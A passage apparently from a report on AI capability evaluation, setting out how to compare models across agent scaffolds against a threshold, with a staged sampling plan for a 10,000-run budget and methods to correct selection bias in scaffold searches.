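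The answer format and scoring method should also stay the same across scaffolds. On matched questions about sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75% to 60% when the models wrote their own answers. The models were the same in both formats, though the scoring methods also differed. A scaffold that turns one format into the other could produce the same reversal, which could be mistaken for a crossover. Gringras's summary describes a simpler example from 2024, when government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed.

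### A sampling plan for a limited budget

Few evaluators have the resources to search thoroughly for every model's strongest scaffold. They can instead screen all the models in a few scaffolds and search further only for models near the threshold. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a system that searches for cheaper scaffolds, narrows its search in a similar way. It explores many candidates, refines the promising ones, and keeps the final test separate.

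Suppose evaluators have six models, a threshold of 65%, 400 tasks and a budget of 10,000 runs. They could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Models | Scaffolds per model | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 6 | 4, the same for all | 100 | 2,400 |
| Search | 2 | 30 new designs | 40 of the first 100 | 2,400 |
| Shortlist | 2 | The 5 best designs | 100 new ones | 1,000 |
| Final score | 2 | The winner | 200 new ones, three times each | 1,200 |

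This uses 7,000 runs and leaves 3,000 for pilots, repairs and repeats. Running all six models in 30 scaffolds on 200 tasks would take 36,000 runs.

The four screening scaffolds should differ in their tools, structure and developer, because four versions of the same loop would show little about how much a model's scores vary between scaffolds. Running every model in all four makes some faults easier to spot, such as a scaffold in which only one company's models fail. It also lets the evaluators combine the models' results to estimate the spread. If a model's scores in different scaffolds have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for that figure from six models could be as narrow as 6 to 12 points. The interval is wider if the scaffolds affect all the models alike, because the six models then provide much the same evidence.

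Next, the evaluators decide which models are close enough to the threshold to justify a search for stronger scaffolds. With a spread of 8 points, the expected best of 30 random scaffolds is about 8 points above the expected best of four. Deliberate design can add more. The self-revising scaffold in *CyberEvolver* gained an average of 13.6 points. A reasonable starting cutoff is therefore 15 points below the threshold. Models A and B, with best scores of 62% and 60%, would go on to the search, but Model C, at 44%, would not. The search would also include any model already above the threshold whose score might be due to luck.

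Both models in the search should get the same computing budget and engineering hours, since unequal tuning would distort the comparison. The search can use the screening transcripts, because the later stages have their own tasks. It can also save money by using tasks that separate good designs from bad ones. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and cut the cost of a search by 67% to 80% with similar results.

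The evaluators should not report search-stage scores as measures of capability, because with 30 designs and 40 tasks, luck could make the best design look up to 16 points better than it is, even if all 30 were equally good. The shortlist corrects much of this error, and the last 200 tasks give an unbiased score for the winner. If possible, those tasks should come from a different source than the first 200, so that a quirk in the first set doesn't carry over. Someone should also read the winning scaffold's code to check that the model, not the scaffold, is solving the tasks.

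Running the plain scaffold with the same number of attempts and tokens shows how much of the gain in the final score came from better design. AISI points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, so varying the budget shows what different attackers might achieve.

Screening can miss a model that does badly in all four shared scaffolds but very well in an unusual one. To estimate how often this happens, the evaluators can pick one of the four rejected models at random and give it the full search. That takes 2,300 runs, which fits within the reserve. If the model gains 25 points, the 15-point band is too narrow, and the other rejected models need the full search too.
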